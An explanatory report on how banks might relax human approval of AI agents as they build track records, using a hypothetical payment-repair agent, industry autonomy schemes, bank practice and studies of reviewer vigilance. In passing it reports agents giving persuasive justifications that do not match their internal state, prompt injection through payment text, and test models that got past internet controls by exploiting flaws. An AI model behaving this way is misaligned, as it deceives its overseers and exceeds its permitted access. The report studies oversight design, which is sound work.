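# Earned autonomy for AI agents in banks: when a good record justifies less human approval

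## What does it mean for a bank's AI agent to earn autonomy?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other systems. In a bank, those steps might include correcting a payment, releasing it, or asking a customer for a missing document. Banks usually begin with per-action approval, in which a person must accept each proposed action before it takes effect. Earned autonomy is the policy of removing those approvals as the agent builds up a track record, which is the log of its actions in one kind of work and the errors found in them. The final stage is monitoring only, where the agent acts without prior approval while people watch the results and can intervene or stop it.

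In *Agentic AI and Banks*, the trade publication PYMNTS distinguishes delegation to AI agents from ordinary automation, which speeds up a bank's work. A bank that delegates must decide which responsibilities software may take on, under what conditions, and who answers for an error that reaches a customer.

### A hypothetical agent that repairs payments

The payment-repair agent is hypothetical. It corrects business payments that failed automatic processing, for example because a bank code is missing or the beneficiary's name does not match the account. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for calculation.

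| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Payments to repair | 200 a day |
| Hard cases among them | 4 a day |
| Cost of one human review | $4 |
| Detection rate (share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices) | 60% |
| Cost of an error in a routine case | $300 |
| Cost of an error in a hard case | $20,000 |

A hard case is a payment with conflicting evidence, unusual features or possible fraud, where errors are more likely or cost more. One error on a hard case costs as much as about 67 routine errors. The table has no row for how often the agent errs because the bank doesn't know that rate and hopes to learn it from the track record.

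### Maker and checker

Banks already split sensitive work between two people. Under maker-checker control, the maker prepares a transaction and the checker approves it before it takes effect. The checker has a chance to catch a mistyped account number before the money moves, and a clerk who wants to steal needs an accomplice. Maker-checker control works better when the two people have different incentives. For loans, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in its 2026 examiners' handbook, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, that an independent approver whose main goal is credit quality can make the process more objective.

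Under per-action approval, the agent is the maker and a person remains the checker, but the checker's job changes, most obviously in volume, because an agent can queue proposals as fast as failed payments arrive. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) lists approval fatigue among the main risks of having people approve everything an agent recommends. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving by habit.

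The agent may also write the explanation that the checker reads. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state, so the agent can give a persuasive justification for a wrong repair. Payment messages add another risk because they contain free text from outsiders. Unlike a clerk, who reads that text as information, a language model may follow it as an instruction and misuse valid credentials.

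An agent's competence as a maker can also change faster than a clerk's. Amazon Web Services points out in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* that an agent can be accurate one day and wrong the next after a change to its prompt or underlying model. A bank also can't discipline an agent, so blame tends to fall on the checker. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which people are liable for outcomes they do not meaningfully control.

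### From shadow mode to monitoring only

Between having no authority and acting alone, an agent can pass through several steps. For the payment-repair agent they look like this:

| Step | Who acts | Who looks, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Staff repair the payment; the agent only records what it would have done | Staff compare the two answers afterwards |
| Per-action approval | The agent proposes a repair, which takes effect once a person accepts it | A reviewer looks at all 200 payments before release |
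| Approval of exceptions, with a retained sample | The agent releases ordinary repairs and holds back exceptions | A reviewer looks at each exception before release, and at a random share of the rest, usually afterwards |
| Monitoring only | The agent releases every repair | People watch error reports, alerts and complaints after release, and can stop the agent |

In shadow mode, staff still do all the work and somebody must then compare their answers with the agent's, so it saves no labour. But the agent's mistakes cannot reach a customer. Staff also decide without seeing the agent's proposal, which makes their answer a more independent test than a reviewer's click on "accept".

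When a person must approve each action, the reviews also produce the agent's track record, but that record includes only the errors that reviewers noticed. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the other 40% are recorded as successes.

When staff approve only exceptions, the agent gains real authority for the first time, and the bank must define what counts as an exception. It can set fixed rules, such as escalating any payment above a certain value or to someone the customer has never paid. It can also let the agent flag doubtful cases, but an agent that misreads a payment may not flag it. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) gives the example of software that approves expenses up to $1,000 and escalates anything larger. Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, argues that technical controls must enforce such boundaries, because a written policy cannot stop an agent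 that still has access.

Both kinds of rule will miss cases that nobody foresaw. To help catch these, people continue to review a random share of actions, called the retained sample, after the bank stops requiring approvals. Because the sample is random, neither the agent nor the exception rules influence which payments people review, and the bank can estimate the error rate among payments that no one would otherwise check. Without this sample, a bank at the monitoring-only level may not discover a misdirected payment until a customer complains.

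In this report, a promotion is a move to lighter approval and a reversion is a return to heavier approval, whether software triggers the change or a person decides on it.

### One action class at a time

The steps apply to an action class, which is a group of actions similar enough in kind, value and difficulty for the bank to judge them on one record. The payment-repair agent might fill in missing bank codes, change beneficiary account numbers and release payments that a fraud filter stopped. A thousand correct bank codes are good evidence that the agent will get the next one right, but weak evidence that it can recognise a forged invoice, which takes a different skill and costs the bank far more to get wrong.

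Classes of task also differ in reversibility. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as executing a financial trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry. They also describe how an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A bank's agent does not usually choose its own work, but its reputation is inflated in the same way if most of the payments it handles are easy and one score covers everything. As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues describe a portfolio of credentials, each tied to a particular skill or context.

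Reavis reaches a similar conclusion more hesitantly. He suggests that a system might deserve to take some actions on its own within set boundaries while needing approval for each of the others, and he asks how anyone could manage this without making the scheme unwieldy. The worry is fair, because narrower classes make each record more consistent but leave fewer cases in it. The payment-repair agent handles 4,000 payments in 20 working days, but only 80 are hard cases. If the bank splits those 80 further by type of problem, it may have only a dozen examples of each.

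### Lending limits as a precedent

Banks have long matched lending authority to experience. A loan officer may approve loans alone up to a set limit, and larger ones go to someone more senior or to a committee. According to the OCC, individual authority is typically faster and makes accountability clear, but it creates undue credit risk if the lender's ethics, knowledge or experience are inadequate for it. Under what the OCC calls laddered authority, how senior the approval must be depends on the size of the loan, any exceptions to policy, the borrower's history and the risk rating.

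Automated lending is also a precedent for having people approve only the exceptions. For many retail loans, software approves or declines some applications without a human decision. It recommends approving or declining the rest, which generally go to staff. The OCC reports that most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic. It wants the appropriate level of management to approve the criteria and a clear audit trail of the process. An agent's behaviour on an unfamiliar case is harder to predict than these systems' because it chooses its own steps rather than applying criteria that the bank wrote in advance.

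The comparison with loan officers also has limits. The OCC's guidance on lending authorities sets no number of sound loans that earns an officer a higher limit, and it recommends no single structure over the others. Managers judge an officer on much more than a tally, including training, conversations and how the officer handled an awkward client. They have to rely more on the tally when judging an agent. But one feature of lending authority applies directly to agents, a ceiling that no performance record can raise. The board generally reviews any commercial loan large enough to damage the bank's financial condition if the borrower defaults, however good the loan officer's history.

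### Published schemes and their numbers

Two posts from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud and AI security, apply the ladder to agents. Reavis published the earlier one in January 2026 as an invitation to discussion. He models his six levels on the scale for self-driving cars. At Level 0 the software only advises. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan or batch, which the software then carries out alone. At Level 3 the software acts independently within boundaries, and at Level 4 people monitor it and handle exceptions. At Level 5 the software sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for any enterprise today. He asks whether any AI should hold Level 4 authority over financial transactions and leaves the answer to each organisation. He gives no numerical test for moving up a level.

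The Cloud Security Alliance supplied numbers a few days later and named its four levels after job titles. An agent at the Intern level reads and reports, a Junior recommends actions and waits for approval, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works independently within a domain and escalates unusual cases.

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Who must sign off |
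|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No figure | Technical owner, business owner |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Above 95% | The same, plus the security team |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Above 99% | The same, plus the risk committee |

Every promotion also requires no critical incidents, a security assessment and evidence of business value. An agent could go from first deployment to the top level in 14 weeks. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance built the four levels into its wider governance scheme in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

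The Cloud Security Alliance defines the Junior level's 95% figure as the share of recommendations that people accept, so it can overstate the agent's accuracy. Suppose the payment-repair agent gets 8% of its repairs wrong, or 16 a day. If reviewers catch 60% of those errors and never reject a correct repair, they reject an average of 9.6 repairs a day. The acceptance rate is then 95.2%, so the agent passes even though only 92% of its repairs are correct.

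The 99% accuracy threshold is also hard to verify, because a Senior agent acts first and notifies people later. A bank that used this gate would need to keep checking a sample of the agent's work, or use a similar method. Even an agent that really was 99% accurate would make almost two wrong payments a day.

The Alliance offers one supporting case, in which an unnamed healthcare IT team was approving more than 95% of an agent's recommendations unchanged by the end of the first month. But the account stops while people are still approving every action, so it provides no evidence about what happened once approval ended.

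AWS proposes a faster mechanism. Its software computes a trust score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions and assigns one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with audit afterwards. To be promoted, an agent must keep its score at least five points above the next tier's minimum for the whole window, which means 96 for the top tier. The software demotes the agent immediately if a separate safety measure falls below its own minimum. For the payment-repair agent, 50 actions are a quarter of a day's work and include one hard case on average. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score. If the accuracy component is the percentage of correct actions, an agent with a perfect score on everything else could get seven repairs in 50 wrong and still score 96.5. AWS offers the weights as a starting template, and a bank would have good reason to change them.

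Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's verifiable history and trust as the private, context-dependent threshold that a delegator sets, so an agent with an excellent reputation can still fall short for a particular task. Agents with little trust face value caps and mandatory oversight. For routine, low-stakes tasks with easily reversed results, an agent whose reputation exceeds the threshold can hold standing permissions, which last beyond a single task. In high-stakes domains, they want permission to cover only the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, they want software to revoke its access immediately.

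Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework mainly for open markets in which agents hire one another. It is a proposal, and they report no trial of it. Applied to the payment-repair agent, it would divide the job in two. Correcting a field in a payment that has not yet left the bank is easy to undo, so the agent could qualify for a standing permission to do it. Releasing the money is much harder to undo, and Tomašev and colleagues name financial transactions among the tasks that need mandatory verification steps, which nobody may skip for efficiency.

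## Are banks relaxing human approval in practice?

Banks have given AI agents more work since 2025, but there is little public evidence that people have stopped approving that work. The banks that discuss their agents say they use more of them, for more tasks, while people still decide on or review the most important steps. None of the banks discussed below has announced that it dropped per-action approval because of an agent's good record. Late in 2026, several US banks tightened other controls on their agents.

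*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating claims of AI adoption sceptically, because the industry has no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return. *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, by the research firm Forrester, calls most current deployments "agentish at best", meaning a language model with some instructions and a few tools. A bank can therefore announce an agent that only writes summaries, and removing human approval from that agent would be little evidence that approval is being relaxed for payments.

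### What banks let their agents do

The fullest descriptions of bank practice come from Reuters' *Wall Street banks ramp up digital assistants* (July 2026) and The Wall Street Journal's *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (June 2025). Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* gives the most detail on BNY, the New York custody bank, but Microsoft sells BNY cloud services and AI tools. HSBC sets out its position in *Trust is the measure of financial innovation*, an opinion article in The Business Times (November 2026).

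| Bank | What the agent does | Effect | Human role or limit | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY | Corrects country codes on cross-border payments | Changes a payment | A person reviews the corrected payment | Microsoft, undated |
| BNY | Writes patches for software vulnerabilities | Changes code | A manager approves the patch | BNY, in The Wall Street Journal, June 2025 |
| UBS | Trades and completes money transfers | Moves money | An adviser first decides on the transaction with the client | Richard James, head of AI product, in Reuters, July 2026 |
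| BNY | Answers clients' questions about payments | Drafts | A manager reviews the reply | Microsoft, undated |
| Morgan Stanley | Sends advisers reminders and recommendations (in preparation) | Informs | Agents may not make portfolio decisions | Koren Maranca, head of AI for wealth management, in Reuters, July 2026 |
| HSBC | Lets clients' own AI tools consult account data | Reads | The tools have read-only access | HSBC, in The Business Times, November 2026 |

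BNY's payment agent is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical payment-repair agent. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and uses a mapping service to work out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. According to Microsoft, BNY deliberately kept the task this narrow because one misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

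Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in BNY's operations, reports that checks which used to take five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. Microsoft adds that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft doesn't say whether the 30 seconds include the reviewer's time. If they do, the reviewer has little time to question a plausible answer on each payment; otherwise, the figure leaves out the time people still spend on approval. Microsoft gives no error rate for the agent, so the faster checks are not evidence that BNY could safely drop the review.

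UBS gives its agents the most direct access to money. They send advisers thousands of alerts a day, for instance when a client's annuity is about to mature. Once the adviser and client have decided what to do, an agent can place the trade and complete the transfer. The person approves the transaction before the agent carries it out, much as in Level 2 of Reavis's scheme, but the agent could still enter the wrong account number afterwards. Reuters doesn't say whether anyone checks the instruction again before the money leaves, or whether UBS asked for a track record before giving its agents this job.

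Other banks have described their plans more clearly than their approval rules. Reuters reported in July that Goldman Sachs is working with Anthropic on agents for trade accounting, client vetting and onboarding. In June 2025, JPMorgan was still deciding case by case how much access to give its agents, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* quotes JPMorgan's technology blog, which describes the next phase as agents that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. By July 2026, JPMorgan saw corporate treasury, the management of companies' cash, as ready for such agents.

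The Singapore bank DBS is also moving from software that follows fixed rules to AI that can plan, use tools and act across several steps, its chief data and transformation officer, Nimish Panchmatia, says in The Business Times' *The next phase of innovation in banking*. This shift lets software attempt more, but it doesn't settle who must approve each step before it takes effect.

Morgan Stanley sets the firmest limit. Maranca told Reuters that there will always be human oversight and that agents will have no autonomy to make decisions on portfolios. She did not make this limit conditional on how well the agents perform, so a good record would not lift it. The bank was nevertheless about to test assistants that talk to clients at any hour, which is a large increase in exposure even if the assistants can't trade.

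Two outside advisers to the industry give a similar picture. Bhavi Mehta, head of advanced analytics for financial services at the consultancy Bain & Company, told Reuters that banks mainly use agents internally and keep a person involved in any critical function. Nacha's *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026) reports that Jagdeep Sahota, a payments adviser, said on a June 2026 panel that he would hold back from letting a model decide on its own to move money. These remarks are impressions rather than counts.

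### More agents and more tasks at BNY

BNY's statements over time allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The bank calls its main agents "digital employees" and gives each one a login and a human manager. In June 2025 it described two kinds, one that patched code and one that validated payment instructions. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that it had more than 100 by October. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reported about 140 in April.

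The agents also do more kinds of tasks than before. Each digital employee now has about two dozen skills, according to Briefly's *BNY's CEO on the firm's newest crop of managers*. A new skill may well be a new action class, for which the agent has no record yet.

Approval seems to have changed much less. Microsoft's article still describes people reviewing the payment agent's work, most of a year after BNY first discussed the agent in public. The article is undated, but its figure of $59.4 trillion in client assets matches the one BNY reported in April 2026, so it probably dates from that spring or later. This is only one supplier's article, so BNY may have relaxed approval for some of its other digital employees.

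Finextra's *From human in the loop to human on the loop* describes a 2025 industry panel, with a BNY speaker, that discussed letting agents handle most decisions while people supervise. The discussion shows interest in lighter approval, but it isn't evidence that BNY has adopted it. The European Banking Authority treats supervision of this kind as a minimum for some highly automated tasks, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

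BNY's process for managing agents borrows a lot from human resources. An idea goes through 16 steps of review boards, compliance checks and model-risk evaluation before it becomes a working agent. The bank is also developing a "Digital Employee Agency" that will decide when a job calls for an agent and handle onboarding, scorecards and retirement. Managers monitor volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes on a dashboard. Together, these would provide most of the information needed to decide whether an agent should have more autonomy, but Microsoft mentions no step at which a good scorecard leads to less human approval.

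Forrester describes BNY's agents as autonomous and quotes Michael Demissie, the bank's head of applied AI, who says the bank can audit every action and logs the reason for it. Such a log helps after an error, but it can't show whether staff approve each action or only monitor the agents, because a bank could keep a complete log either way.

### When reviewers reject correct work

When a bank reads an agent's track record, it should consider why reviewers sent responses back. At BNY, the team behind the payments agent noticed that reviewers were sending back some of its responses. According to Microsoft, the responses weren't wrong, but the reviewers were used to doing the work differently. The team responded with coaching, recalibration and retraining.

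A bank that counts every rejection as an error would therefore underrate its agent. Suppose the payment-repair agent gets four of its 200 daily repairs wrong (2%), and reviewers catch 60% of errors, or 2.4 a day on average. If they also reject 5% of the 196 correct repairs out of habit, that adds 9.8 rejections. The acceptance rate is then 93.9%, below the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% gate, although 98% of the repairs are correct. In the earlier calculation, an agent with only 92% correct repairs passed the same gate because reviewers missed some of its errors and never rejected correct repairs.

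If a bank coaches reviewers to reject fewer responses, the acceptance rate will rise even if the agent has not improved, and some reviewers may start to approve responses with real errors. The bank could give a sample of the rejected responses to a second reviewer who isn't told they were rejected, to distinguish the agent's mistakes from the first reviewers' habits. Microsoft doesn't say how BNY established that the rejected responses were right.

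### Staged release without a published threshold

Morgan Stanley describes the clearest staged release, but each stage only adds more clients. Its workplace business, which administers employee stock plans for companies, has opened its systems to clients' AI agents. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that a limited group of clients already had access and that the bank expected to extend it to roughly 3,400 by the following year. Starting small limits the damage from an early fault. But adding clients extends the same permissions to more people without giving an agent new ones, as a promotion would, so a bank could complete the whole rollout without removing any approvals.

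HSBC lets corporate clients connect their own AI tools to authorised account information through HSBCnio, its platform for payments, cash, foreign exchange and trade finance, but the tools cannot make transactions. HSBC could later give them more authority in stages. It says it plans to add more transaction services and AI features over time, but it has not said that a good record of reading data would entitle a client's tool to send a payment. Such a record would be weak evidence anyway, because reading a balance doesn't test whether the tool can pay the right supplier.

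News and web searches on approval at BNY, HSBC, Morgan Stanley, UBS and JPMorgan found no bank that has published the error rate, sample size or length of record it requires before relaxing human approval. The searches covered approval arrangements in general, not thresholds specifically, so they could have missed a figure in a technical paper or a filing. Banks may also have thresholds they don't publish. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't check whether a bank required 50 error-free actions or 50,000 before it relaxed approval.

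At least one large bank may not have settled the matter. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes asking an executive at a global bank whether an agent's limits could change as soon as circumstances did. The bank executive found the question difficult and said it needed more analysis. Pan doesn't name the bank, and he works for a technology supplier and argues that requiring too much human approval wastes the savings from automation. He was also asking about rapid changes in authority, which a bank could find difficult even if it could manage to give an agent more authority every few months.

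### What surveys measure

Surveys are a poor guide to how much autonomy banks give AI agents because they mostly count adoption. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found in June 2026 that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to Reuters, which gives no sample size. A bank that runs an agent in shadow mode would count the same as one whose agent releases payments without human approval.

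The headline figure in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* concerns what banks can do after an AI model misbehaves, and it covers AI models in general, many of which take no actions. A bank might require human approval for every payment or for none, whether or not it has a kill switch. Neither survey shows how many banks let an agent change a customer's payment without a person approving it first, which is the figure needed to tell whether banks are relaxing approval.

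### Tighter limits since the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited software flaws to enter outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. In American Banker's *OpenAI's security incident offers three lessons for banks*, bank executives did not reject agents, but wanted controls in place before granting them autonomy.

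Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened controls on AI agents out of concern that models could escape safeguards (*Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*). Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* carries the full report. The sources are anonymous, and some claims rest on more sources than others.

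| What banks are doing, according to Hindustan Times | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing kill switches, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | Four |
| Testing, reinforcing or extending access controls, some of which already existed | Three |
| Restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities, and isolating test systems from daily operations | Two |
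| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

The evidence is strongest for narrower access and the review of kill switches. Only one source reported the cap on running time. One source also said that the breach had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. The same report said that no bank had suffered such an incident, although several had set up teams to check their own systems for similar weaknesses.

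These measures limit what agents can reach and how long they can run, but they do not necessarily bring back human approval. None of the sources describes a bank that again requires a person to approve actions its agent had been taking alone. For the payment-repair agent, a narrower login might block access to payments outside its queue, and a time limit might end each session after an hour, but neither would change who approves a corrected bank code. A bank could also tighten access so that it can later relax approval, since an agent that can reach less can do less harm.

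Banks were also reacting to how other firms' models behaved under test, not to their own agents' performance, so an agent with a spotless record could still have lost access. That is reasonable if the incident reveals a weakness the bank's agent might share, because months of correct payment repairs are little evidence of whether the agent could get past a security control. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former OCC official, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing and validation did not reveal.

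One of the sources also said that banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved its actions. Banks want these records for investigating incidents, but the approval entry would also help them decide whether to give an agent more autonomy, because they could compare its errors on actions with and without human approval.

### Customers' own agents

Banks have been stricter still with agents that customers bring from outside. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked them, according to Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*. According to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Citi bars these agents from logging into accounts or transacting directly, but allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers. Morgan Stanley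 has blocked third-party agents from its platforms, though a source familiar with the bank said it had not seen rogue agents there. It is unclear from the article whether the block affects the stock-plan clients to whom Morgan Stanley had opened its systems months earlier.

Some customers give an agent their username and password, which makes its activity hard to distinguish from their own, so the bank can't build a track record for the agent. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, told Daly that limiting access is right until agents carry verifiable credentials that identify them and show what their owners have authorised. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure that a human authorises any money leaving an account.

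## When is approving every action worth its cost?

If people review all 200 of the payment-repair agent's daily proposals at $4 each, the bank spends $800 a day, or $200,000 over a year of 250 working days. Whether the review is worth that cost depends on how many errors the reviewers stop and what those errors would have cost.

### What review costs

*Where AI agents pay off*, a 2026 guide from the consulting firm McKinsey, puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, account for another 20 to 25%. On those figures, removing all oversight would cut the variable cost of a task by roughly three-quarters, while halving the price of the model would cut it by an eighth at most.

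McKinsey credits the figures to its own analysis and gives no sample or method. The figures leave out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so the saving on total costs would be smaller. They also may not describe approval of every action. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of an agent's runs. Reviewing every run would take five to ten times as much work.

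Spending a high share on review can still be worthwhile, because the share leaves out the losses that review prevents. An agent can also save money while people check its work. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams oversee the agents, and the cost per customer still falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

Those who want to loosen approval also say that people can't keep up with the volume of actions to approve. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, accepted much of this argument in a June 2026 consultation. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any one. It favours having people set the limits within which agents work and other AI systems alert them to problems. Pan,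 the MongoDB executive, argues in The Business Times for keeping human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud or a large transfer to a new counterparty, and dropping it for work such as assembling documents.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At the payment-repair agent's volume, the difference would be about 19 reviews a day, or $77.

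### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

The other argument for loosening approval is that reviewers stop looking closely when almost every proposal is right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the AI company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked their permission before running commands, and partway through each session one request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

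Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not hurt their own projects. A bank employee who is accountable for a lost payment may read more carefully. Low stakes are less likely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session.

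People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they know what to look for. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. At 10%, taking the majority vote of seven students increased the misses, because a majority tends to be wrong when most individuals are. If the payment-repair agent gets 2% of its repairs wrong, its errors are a fifth as common as the cancerous cells were at 10%.

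Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a medical-labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, but some workers received feedback on a separate stream in which half the images were cancerous. Those workers missed fewer cancerous cells. A bank could similarly plant known errors in the approval queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. This would also give the bank a measured detection rate to replace the 60% assumed for the payment-repair agent.

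Reviewers are poor judges of their own vigilance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions fared. Practice may explain part of that gain, but the gain is consistent with Epping and colleagues' finding that feedback helps. Skilled programmers caught more faults than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no difference. For payment repairs, this suggests choosing reviewers who know payments well.

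The design of the approval screen also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. A bank that makes reviewers redo every repair they reject therefore gives them a reason to click "accept". It could send rejected repairs to someone else instead.

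Most of these participants worked outside banks, but one large experiment recruited bank staff. The European Commission tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from one programmed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

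### What experienced users do

People often choose to require less approval as they gain experience with agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

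This is close to the move from per-action approval to monitoring only, but it didn't require a track record. Some users may have changed the default only because it annoyed them. Interrupting an agent also works better for code, where a programmer can often undo a bad edit, than for payments it has already released.

Anthropic's later data suggest that people look harder at some requests than at others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Plans may need more changes than single commands, so differences in attention may not explain the whole gap. Still, a bank might get more from a reviewer who considers one proposed method for repairing a batch of payments than from one who clicks through 200 separate repairs.

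### What approval provides besides caught errors

The first reason to keep approval is that it makes a person responsible for each payment. After a loss, the bank can ask that person what they saw and why they accepted it. The FSB's consultation says that people and institutions remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Pan, who wants fewer approvals, concedes that a checkpoint may have to stay for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. But this responsibility means little if the reviewer has no time to judge the repair.

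Approval also deters fraud. An outsider who hides instructions in a payment message, or an employee who tampers with the agent's settings, has to get the altered payment past a person as well as the agent. If they don't try because they expect a review, the log shows no fraud and no intervention. The bank therefore can't tell from the number of rejections whether a checkpoint that catches nothing is useless or working well.

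Finally, a track record requires reviewers to label repairs as right or wrong. That is a good reason to review some payments, but a weak reason to review all of them. Continuing to review a 10% sample of routine repairs would cost about $78 a day, compared with $784 for all of them. Epping and colleagues also warn that models trained on biased human labels can inherit the bias, so an automated checker trained on past approvals could learn to overlook the errors that reviewers missed.

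According to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), the European Banking Authority's concerns about human oversight extend to repetitive middle- and back-office tasks. So they cover even the routine work where approval looks easiest to drop.

### The break-even error rate

Without review, the expected loss on a payment is the error rate multiplied by the loss per error. With review, the bank pays for the review and still bears the loss from errors that the reviewer misses. Approval is cheaper when

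error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of a review.

Dividing both sides by the detection rate and the loss gives the break-even error rate:

break-even error rate = cost of a review ÷ (detection rate × loss per error).

If the agent errs more often than this, approval pays for itself. The payment-repair agent has two very different break-even rates:

| | Routine cases | Hard cases |
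|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 196 | 4 |
| Daily cost of reviewing them all | $784 | $16 |
| Expected loss avoided per error reviewed | 0.6 × $300 = $180 | 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 4 ÷ 180, about 2.2% | 4 ÷ 12,000, or 1 in 3,000 |
| What that rate looks like | About 4 errors a day | One error in 750 working days |

Suppose the agent gets 1% of routine cases and 1% of hard cases wrong. Reviewing the routine cases prevents about $353 of losses a day but costs $784, so the bank should stop reviewing them. Reviewing the hard cases prevents $480 of losses a day and costs $16, so it should continue. Dropping approval only for routine cases would save the bank 98% of its review costs.

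The same agent would narrowly miss the Cloud Security Alliance's threshold for its top level, which requires accuracy above 99%. That threshold is stricter than the break-even rule for routine repairs, but for hard repairs it allows up to 30 times the error rate that the rule does.

Before dropping approval, the bank needs good evidence that the agent's true error rate is below the break-even rate, which is 2.2% for routine cases and 1 in 3,000 for hard ones. An absence of recorded errors isn't enough by itself. Showing a rate as low as 1 in 3,000 takes thousands of cases, and the agent handles four a day.

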